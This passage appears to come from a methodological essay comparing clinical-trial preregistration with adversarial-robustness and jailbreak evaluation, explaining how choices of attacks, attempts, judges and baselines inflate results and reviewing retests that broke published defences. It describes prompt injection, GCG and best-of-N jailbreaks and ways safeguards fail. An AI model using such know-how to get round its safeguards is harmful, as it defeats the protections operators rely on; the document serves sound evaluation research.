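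If discrepancies had declined steadily, later audits should also have found fewer of them, but the meta-analysis found no association between the year of an audit and the discrepancies it found (p = 0.83). This test is weak because an audit may cover trials that are many years old, and the audits differed greatly in their methods.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change, although it counted positive results and did not measure switching. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), each with direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the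 later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Registration could have produced this drop by preventing investigators from choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make those measures the primary outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

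Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** Investigators compared the treatment with a placebo in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so this hardly changed.
- **Less industry money.** Companies had contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect.
- **Publication bias.** Nearly all of the institute's large trials reach print, and a habit of suppressing null results would have raised the share of benefits.
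- **Weaker treatments.** Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, but regulators had already approved all of the treatments in these trials.
- **Better ordinary care.** Heart patients now receive better routine treatment, which leaves less for a new one to add. The study could not rule this out.
- **Closer supervision.** The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. This too remains possible.

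Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, so the data cannot distinguish the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000.

The dates in their tables make prospective registration a less likely cause. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, as did one of the seven that started later. Success had thus become rare even among trials planned before the registry existed. Registering midway could still have constrained the investigators, but only if they had not yet seen the results.

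The type of outcome changed as well. About half of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs of disease, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, but only four of the later ones did. This change explains little of the drop, because benefits also became rarer among the trials that counted deaths or clinical events, from 7 of 14 trials to 1 of 21.

The older success rate may be the one that needs explaining. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is about half the rate in the NHLBI trials before 2000, but well above the 8% afterwards. Selective reporting or a run of effective new treatments could have raised the earlier NHLBI figure.

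### Registration, pre-analysis plans and registered reports

The medical mandates require fairly little detail in a plan, since the registries have no dedicated section for hypotheses or statistical analysis. Researchers in other fields have tried more detailed commitments, and their experience suggests what a stricter mandate might achieve.

Suppose economists want to test a job-training programme. A bare registration might give the outcome only as "earnings after one year". That leaves open whether to include people without work, how to treat a few very high incomes, and which differences between participants to adjust for. In a pre-analysis plan, the economists settle these questions before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also sends the plan to peer reviewers before any results exist. If they approve it, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results,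 provided the authors carry out the study as planned.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, compared registration alone with registration plus a detailed plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021 and looked for signs of p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance. Frequent p-hacking makes published test statistics cluster just above the significance threshold. Registered and unregistered trials showed no meaningful difference in p-hacking, but registered trials with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less of it.

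Although the trials in this sample were randomised, plans were not randomly assigned to them. Economists who write a complete plan may be more careful in other ways, or may work on questions with fewer plausible analyses. Unregistered trials are still a useful comparison, because if careful economists were simply drawn to every kind of advance commitment, registration without a plan should have looked better than it did.

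Psychologists have found similarly little benefit from preregistration without prior review. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. But they had larger samples, and their authors more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

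Larger samples complicate the comparison because they make real effects easier to detect. Preregistration could have removed some false positives while the larger samples added true ones, leaving the total unchanged. The similar effect sizes are harder to explain this way, since less selective reporting should have made them smaller.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

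The choice of topic could explain part of this gap. Researchers may prefer a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications, which often test disputed findings. But even among the 30 that were not replications, only half had a positive result. Differences in topic would have to be very large to explain all of the remaining gap.

A registered report combines several remedies, so comparing registered reports with ordinary articles does not show how much each remedy contributes. Reviewers can insist on a precise plan, authors no longer need a positive result to get published, and the journal cannot reject a study because its findings are dull. The much higher rate of positive results in ordinary articles therefore reflects unpublished null results as well as switched outcomes and flexible analyses.

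Detail and early review probably matter more than registration alone, although none of these three comparisons assigned the formats at random. The timing of the review may also help explain why PRE-REPORT found no effect. Its reviewers received the plan after the trial was over, so they could object to a vague or altered outcome but could not improve the plan. Reviewers of a registered report see the plan while the authors can still change it and don't yet know which version would give the better result.

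## The attack configuration and the changes that inflate a result

Whether an undisclosed change to the attack configuration inflates a result depends on which part the authors changed and whether their paper promotes a defence or an attack. Adding an attack to the test of a defence does not give researchers another chance of a favourable result, as adding an outcome to a clinical trial does, because the model then has one more attack to withstand.

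### Why an extra attack cannot raise robust accuracy

Suppose a team runs a suite of attacks on n inputs. For input i, let cᵢ be 1 if the model classifies the unaltered input correctly and 0 if it does not. Let sᵢₐ be 1 if the model still classifies the input correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which all of these values are 1:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ × ∏ₐ sᵢₐ),

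where ∏ₐ multiplies the values for every attack in the suite. If the team adds an attack, each input's term gains one more factor. That factor is 0 or 1, so no term can grow, and neither can R.

For example, a model might classify 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of the 900 and attack B breaks 350, including 200 that A also breaks. Together the attacks break 300 + 350 − 200 = 450 images, so the model still classifies 450 correctly and its robust accuracy is 45%. If the authors drop B, that count rises to 600 and they can report 60% for the same model.

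The rule applies only to scores that require an image to survive every attack. The model's accuracy is 60% under A alone and 55% under B alone, a mean of 57.5%. Adding an attack that causes no errors would raise the mean to 68.3%, while robust accuracy would stay at 45%. Authors who report a mean over attacks can therefore raise it by adding weak attacks.

More steps and restarts work like extra attacks, as long as the attack keeps any adversarial example it finds. A run of 100 steps then includes everything the first 20 steps found. This no longer holds if researchers also change the step size, or if they check only the final image, since a later step can undo an earlier success. A rerun from new random starting points can also give a slightly higher robust accuracy by chance.

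A larger perturbation limit ε cannot raise the true robust accuracy, because it allows every change that a smaller limit does. If measured accuracy rises with ε, one of the attacks is probably failing.

Adding attacks to the suite late is therefore conservative for a paper that proposes a defence. Omitting attacks, using fewer steps or setting smaller limits inflates the result, and so does defining the attacker's success more strictly. If researchers decide after the test that an attack on a picture of a ship counts only if the model outputs "frog", every attacked ship that the model labels "truck" becomes a success for the defence.

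### Attack papers benefit from the opposite changes

Researchers who propose a new attack gain from a larger limit, more attempts and a looser criterion. Some count a request as broken if any of several variants of the attack works. Under that rule, adding a variant can raise the success rate but cannot lower it.

| Part of the configuration | Change that flatters a defence | Change that flatters an attack |
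|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows or controls less | The attacker knows or controls more |
| Norm | Only the norm the model trained on | The norm under which the model is weakest |
| Perturbation limit | Smaller | Larger |
| Attack suite | Strong attacks left out | More variants, any of which may succeed |
| Steps and restarts | Fewer | More |
| Attempts | One per request | Many per request |
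| Test inputs | Inputs that are hard to attack | Inputs that are easy to attack |
| Judge | Misses real successes | Flags harmless responses |
| Success criterion | Stricter | Looser |
| Baselines | Older defences under heavier attack | Rival attacks with smaller budgets |

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity. Unequal numbers of attempts violate conceptual coherence even if the judge is perfect. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, the comparison lacks measurement validity, even when everything else is equal.

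### Threat model, norm and perturbation limit

A small change in what the attacker can reach may affect the result more than the choice of attack. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published the results for both settings, but a developer could have run the same tests, reported only the coding results and claimed perfect resistance.

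For images, the choice of norm has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes a model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. At first the training also improved its resistance under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values. With further training, resistance to ℓ1 changes fell while resistance to ℓ∞ changes stayed about the same. A paper that reported only the ℓ∞ result would not have shown the decline.

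*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) measured how much testing under a single norm can overstate robustness, using ten defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The models' average accuracy across several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The gap between the average and the worst case was therefore 11.2 points. The paper's abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points, but its detailed results show that 23.5 is the drop from the ℓ∞ score.

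The size of the drop also depends on the limit the tester sets for each norm. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 change of about 96. Talluri's ℓ1 limits ranged from 1 to 10, which is much less in total, but a limit of 10 lets the attacker turn ten colour values from 0 to full brightness. No conversion makes such a change equivalent to a faint alteration of the whole picture. The study also comes from a single researcher and uses one dataset, so 23.5 points is best read as an example of how large the effect can be.

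Talluri takes the worst case to be the lowest accuracy under any one norm. A stricter measure counts only the images that survive the attacks in every norm. In the example of attacks A and B, the first measure gives 55% and the second gives 45%. If a plan specified only "worst-case accuracy", researchers could choose between these two figures later.

Testing a single perturbation limit can also mislead. OpenAI found that testing too narrow a range of perturbation sizes could reverse conclusions about which models were more robust. It recommended testing sizes up to the largest that still leave the image recognisable to a person.

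An attack under another norm does not refute a claim of robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Such a narrow claim is legitimate if the authors intended it from the start, but misleading if they planned to test three norms and mentioned only the one on which the defence did well.

### Settings and implementation

Different implementations of the same named attack can produce different results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) against a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. They varied details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across configurations with a system message, which gives the model general instructions, and was 47% without one.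 A researcher might choose any of these setups in good faith. Part of the range from 71% to 85% could be chance, since each configuration was tested on only 100 requests.

Another of their experiments measured the effect of one token (a unit of text that a language model processes). Llama 2 begins each reply with a token for a space. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91% of the requests when the code allowed for this token, but on only 63% when it did not. Someone who tested a defence with the faulty code would have concluded that 37% of the attacks failed, when the corrected figure was 9%.

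Errors can also favour the attacker. Users of a hosted model can send it only text, and no text produces certain sequences of tokens. Several attack programs search over tokens directly and do not catch all of these impossible sequences. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a set of testing tools, applied a stricter filter to 3,000 GCG runs. The filter caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and 94% of the runs were affected. An attack that relies on such a sequence gives the attacker more power than its stated threat model allows.

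A registered plan that named only "GCG, 250 steps" would fit all these versions. Naming the exact code would stop authors from switching between versions after they saw the results, but it would not reveal a bug.

### Number of attempts

The formula for repeated attempts gives an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, although neither the attack nor the model has changed. That calculation assumes that all requests are equally hard. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats the success probability as unknown and models it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose half of the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average for one attempt is still 1%, but only about 43%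 of the requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts. For a given average, unequal difficulty can only lower the result over many attempts compared with equal difficulty.

Real results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all cases were equally difficult and attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A reader therefore cannot calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, so authors need to report both.

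Some published comparisons give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for a new method, generation exploitation, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. For each request, the new method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single response. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during its search.

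They also repeated the new method's experiment on two Llama 2 models to see whether the settings themselves mattered. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made word choice more random. Greater randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, which could then succeed over many attempts. The original study had presented some settings as making models more vulnerable, which was true mainly for an attacker with many attempts.

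Attacks on language models have no perturbation limit to make them comparable, so *AdversariaLLM* records each attack's effort as the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of computing operations. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from that of sampling responses to it. GCG uses most of its effort to find a prompt, whereas an attack that tries thousands of random misspellings uses most of its effort to sample responses. With the same number of queries, one of these attacks could still use far more computation than the other.

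Developers also differ in how they report results from repeated attack attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 gave a single score. The companies also used different tests, so their results would not be directly comparable even if the number of attempts were the same.

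### Test inputs

Test sets for jailbreaks typically contain 100 to 500 requests, and Beyer and colleagues list papers that used subsets of only 40 to 159. Many papers explain poorly, or not at all, how the subset was chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a ten-point difference between two attacks on sets of this size could be due to chance.

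Researchers have good reasons to use small sets of requests. With its default settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for each request. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small experiments speed up research and can reveal large effects, and cite work that showed very high success rates with only 50 requests. Choosing the 50 requests in advance takes no extra work and prevents researchers from keeping only the most favourable ones.

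The content of the requests affects the result, as does their number. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be acceptable for two. The comparison had reported a success rate of more than 80% for this category on two OpenAI models. An attack looks powerful on such a set because few of the requests clearly warrant refusal.

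### Judge and success criterion

A judge's errors can push the measured success rate up or down. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first model, but recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. Reporting only that the judge is "80% accurate" would hide this difference in its errors.

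Something similar happened in a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge rated o1's responses safe for 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Claude's for 78.9%, as estimated by Beyer and colleagues from the paper's charts. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. But the judge had underestimated both models' safety, Claude's by more. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant.

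Two widely used judges can also disagree. Beyer and colleagues used both to assess more than five million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The attack success rates they produced differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models. The responses had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate, but either at least one was wrong or the two applied different criteria.

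A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses as harmful. If the errors are independent, after 100 attempts at each request the judge will have flagged at least one response to about 63% of the requests. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have the same measured success rate under a judge that made no errors.

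*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that false positives are common in practice. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses to attacks, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and confirmed only 1,437. The best-of-N attack, which may try up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied the success rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. This may understate the success rate of an attack that produces several flagged responses to the same request, because at least one of them is then more likely to be truly harmful.

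Some attacks use a judge to guide their search. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rephrased requests persuasively had the highest average success rate, 52.7%, when the language model that wrote the rephrasings also served as the judge. A separately trained classifier put the rate at 6.7%. The two judges applied different criteria, so shared preferences between writer and judge may not explain the whole gap, but a plan should state whether the final judge had any part in the attack.

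### Baselines

A jailbreak should work better than repeating the unaltered request. Many papers don't test this, because they give their attack dozens of attempts and the unaltered request only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the number of attempts matters. The large comparison of jailbreaks had given each of 17 methods about 50 attempts. On a version of Llama 2, the best method succeeded on 88% of the requests, and one unaltered attempt succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues instead sent each unaltered request 50 times, at a setting that made the responses very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap between this result and the best method's means little. Most of the other methods had scored below 60%, so repeating the request may have beaten them.

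Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support this. Their version of Llama 2 successfully answered none of 50 unaltered requests when each had one attempt. After 100 attempts per request, a language-model judge counted successes on 50% of the requests, and one researcher, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered request the same budget as the attack and reporting the single-attempt result alongside it.

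Authors can also choose settings that make a competing attack look worse. Beyer and colleagues note that papers usually run GCG for its full default number of steps, which makes it look slow, although it achieves substantial success with far fewer. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. If both differ, the comparison is informative only when one attack is better in every respect.

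### Choosing the best of many configurations

A team that tries many versions of an attack will usually report the best one. This inflates the success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes and every version has the same budget.

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good configurations, each with a true success rate of 30%, on 100 independent prompts apiece. Chance moves each measured rate away from 30%, with a standard deviation of

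√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring configuration will therefore average about 38.6%, even though none is better than the others. With 50 prompts the figure would be about 42%, and with 400 about 34%. If all 20 configurations face the same prompts, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation is smaller.

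The remedy is to select the configuration on one set of prompts and report its success rate on another. The winning configuration's extra eight or nine points came from luck on the first set, so it will average 30% on fresh prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between measuring the best attack on fresh prompts and measuring it on the prompts used to find it. They cite GPTFuzzer, a jailbreak method, as an example of the second.

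The remedy works only if the team uses the second set once. If the team dislikes the result and goes back to the first set to try again, the second set becomes part of the selection. Splitting a small collection also makes the final figure less precise. With 50 prompts for the report, its standard deviation is about 6.5 points.

Testing on fresh inputs also cannot correct for a lenient judge or a generous budget. If the team tries five judges and keeps the one that counts the most successes, that judge will be just as lenient on new prompts. Fresh inputs remove only the part of the advantage that came from luck, so a registered plan would be most useful for choices like these.

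Selection can inflate a defence's result in the same way. If a team compares 20 equally robust versions of a model on separate sets of 1,000 images and reports the best, a true robust accuracy of 45% will appear as about 48%. With 10,000 images per version, the inflation falls to about one point. Chance is therefore a smaller problem in tests with many images than a missing attack, which made a difference of 15 points in the example of attacks A and B.

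### Comparisons between defences

Most defence papers claim that their model is more robust than earlier ones, so the difference between two scores matters as much as either score. Testing one model with more attacks than the other can distort that difference in either direction. Suppose an older defence and a new one both have a robust accuracy of 45% under attacks A and B. If the authors run both attacks on the older defence but only A on their own, they may report 60% against 45%, a gain that does not exist. If they run both on their own defence but copy the older one's score from a paper that used only A, their defence will look worse than it is.

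Even an attack that the authors add for both models can favour one of them:

| | Robust accuracy under A | Robust accuracy under A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 60% | 45% |
| Defence Y | 50% | 48% |

Attack B lowers both scores, as it must, but also reverses the ranking. A team proposing Y would have a reason to add B after seeing the results for A. Adding an attack late is therefore conservative for a claim about one defence, but not for a claim that one defence beats another.

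Using the same attack suite on two defences does not guarantee that it tests them equally hard, either. Many jailbreak attacks, including GCG, try to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence trained against GCG. It resists other attacks of this kind fairly well but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request. A suite of attacks similar to GCG would therefore overstate R2D2's advantage over a defence trained differently. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, are meant to remove this advantage, but using them means that the suites are no longer identical.

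### Why the rules for trials do not carry over directly

Extra attempts raise an attack's success rate just as extra outcomes raise a trial's chance of a false positive. But robust accuracy requires the model to withstand every attack, like a trial that counts as positive only if the treatment improves every outcome. Adding an outcome to such a trial makes a false positive less likely.

An audit of robustness papers should therefore distinguish between kinds of discrepancy. The COMPare team counted undeclared new outcomes as misreporting, which made sense for trials. In a defence paper, an undeclared extra attack usually makes the result more credible, whereas an undeclared omission could account for the entire claimed improvement. In an attack paper, undeclared additions are the more serious problem. Authors should disclose every change, but readers need to know whether it could inflate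 the result to judge how much it matters.

Keeping to the plan also guarantees less than it does in medicine. A well-run randomised trial that measures its planned outcome gives an estimate of the treatment's effect that is correct on average. A robustness test that follows its plan still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks have broken many published defences. Weak planned attacks will inflate the result even if nobody changes them.

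## Evidence of selective reporting in robustness papers

When researchers retest published defences, they usually find them weaker than the original papers reported, and sometimes find no robustness at all. A registry addresses changes that authors make after seeing results, but a defence can fail a retest without any such change, so these failures alone do not prove that the field needs a registry.

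### Retests of published defences

The evidence goes back at least to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then retested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They covered the accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, and tested each defence under its own threat model.

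Seven of the nine defences made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no proper gradient. Projected gradient descent then searches in the wrong direction and fails, even though adversarial examples exist. Attacks that worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The claims made for the remaining two defences, which both trained the model on adversarial examples, held up.

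One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones. The paper that introduced it reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding had a robust accuracy of 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

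Authors soon began to test their defences more thoroughly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected from three major conferences. One paper had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for its adversarially trained model after running attacks of only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, but accuracy fell to 0.16% in the retest.

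We cannot estimate the failure rate among all defences from these thirteen failures, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas. They do state that they reported on every defence they initially selected, so they did not choose which defences to report based on the results.

The broadest comparison comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack and ran its four attacks with fixed settings on 49 models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The median drop was about 4 points among the 46 models listed in the main text. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported, but its original evaluation used an attack with 180 restarts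 of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which could explain a few of the smallest differences. Several other authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code, so the retest left out their defences.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language-model defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to keep that rate near zero. Eight months earlier, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had counted more than 50 defences broken by outside researchers in earlier robustness research. They expected fewer such retests of language-model defences because of the computing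 required. The twelve-defence study is not strong evidence against this prediction, since its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have large computing resources.

The 48 lower scores out of 49 do not suggest selective reporting, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and even honestly reported results would tend to fall in a retest. In medicine, a long run of smaller effects in repeated trials would suggest selective reporting.

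### Four explanations for a lower score

Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy under attack A, and a retest that adds attack B finds 45%. The gap could have arisen in at least four ways.

| Explanation | What the authors did | Outcome switching? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Ran only A and believed it was strong enough | No |
| Coding error | Ran B, but a bug made it fail | No |
| Omitted result | Ran B, saw 45% and reported only A | Yes, if undisclosed |
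| Narrowed threat model | Planned to cover attackers who can use B, then excluded them after seeing 45% | Yes, if undisclosed |

There is plenty of evidence that robustness papers use weak attacks. One of the nine papers from 2018 tested a randomised model with a single gradient step. Another dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", which suggests that its authors had not run one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions two other defences that were tested with only 7 and 10 steps of projected gradient descent. A registry would not have prevented these mistakes, since researchers can also plan weak attacks in advance.

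A coding error in a shared library can affect many papers. Pintor and colleagues found one in the versions of projected gradient descent in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned only the image from the last step of the search, so anyone who used it could have missed attacks that succeeded at earlier steps.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes an error in the evaluation of SABRE, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. SABRE processes each input before classifying it. The evaluation code replaced the gradient of this step with a crude estimate, although the actual gradient was available and more useful. When Carlini changed the one line responsible, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The SABRE paper's own figures had contained a warning sign, since the model was more accurate on a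 speech dataset under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%).

None of these retests documents a case in which authors ran a strong attack and did not report it. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because neither the paper nor the released model would show an unreported run.

A narrowed threat model is also hard to detect. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues tested each defence under the threat model in its paper, so a claim could survive if its authors had already narrowed it. Nasr and colleagues assumed an adaptive attacker with ample computing power, whereas many papers on language-model defences had used fixed lists of attack texts. The gap between the two sets of results would be the same whether the original authors had never considered such an attacker or had excluded one after a poor result.

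SABRE's threat model was disputed after publication. The paper called the defence "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". According to Carlini, the authors later told him that they meant the defence to resist only the attacks considered in the paper. This is one side's account of a private exchange, and it does not establish what the authors had planned or which attacks they had run before publication.

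### Why a retest cannot identify the cause

A retest starts from the published paper and the finished model, so it can show that the original attack was weak, but not whether the authors had also tried a stronger one. In the retest of thermometer encoding, the original attack reproduced the published 80%, and a stronger attack gave 30%. A weak attack is therefore enough to explain the published figure, but the retest would have given the same results whether the authors never tried a stronger attack or tried one and left it out.

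Diagnostic tools have the same limitation. Pintor and colleagues describe six ways in which an attack can fail, all technical, and a numerical indicator for each, such as a check on whether the search was still improving when it stopped. The indicators need an attack run to examine, so they cannot reveal runs that researchers did not report.

Researchers often diagnose useless gradients by looking for five warning signs, such as a single-step attack outperforming a multi-step one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that these signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist even when its apparent robustness comes from useless gradients.

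Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams that developed all thirteen defences, and all but one acknowledged that the new attacks worked. These responses confirm the lower scores but do not show which attacks the teams had tried before publication.

Neither the retests of robustness papers nor the reanalyses of jailbreak papers had a dated plan to compare with the published paper. The reanalyses found unequal numbers of attempts and lenient judges, but they cannot show whether the researchers chose those settings before or after seeing the results. The COMPare team could settle such questions for many clinical trials because it had a registry entry or protocol from before the trial.

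Researchers who have examined past robustness claims mostly blame poor methods for overstated results. Schwinn and colleagues attribute early overoptimistic claims largely to faulty evaluation practices, and Nasr and colleagues point to static tests and weak attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. These explanations fit the technical evidence well and could account for most of the overstatement. However, they provide almost no information about how often switching occurs, since a team that uses weak attacks can also report them selectively.

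### RAISED and its adaptive tests

A recent paper shows how hard it can be to tell switching from a legitimate limit on a claim. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained language models to resist prompt injections hidden in the output of tools such as email. They tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as online banking and booking travel. The success rate of static attacks against one Gemma model fell from 39.5% to 1.0%.

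Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, a program that rewrites the hidden text in response to a reward for success. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the program could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. They describe these runs in an appendix and point out that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. They restrict their claims to static attacks and call resistance to adaptive ones an open question.

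The paper discloses both the runs and the reason for setting them aside, so this is not outcome switching. The decision went against the team's interest, since a less careful group could have presented the zeros as proof that its defence withstood an adaptive attack. The main text and the three benchmarks the team used all limit the threat model to static attacks. The abstract omits this restriction, so a reader who stops there could take the claim to be broader than it is.

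If the reward was zero for most combinations, it was presumably above zero for others, but the paper does not identify them or give their results. They might involve only undefended models or include RAISED itself. Readers also cannot tell whether the team settled on static attacks before or after it ran PISmith.

The restriction matters in practice. The paper mainly compares RAISED with SecAlign++, which comes from the same work as the defence MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks was 2%, and Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. RAISED would not necessarily fail in the same way, but its 1.0% rate on static attacks is little reason to expect it to do better.

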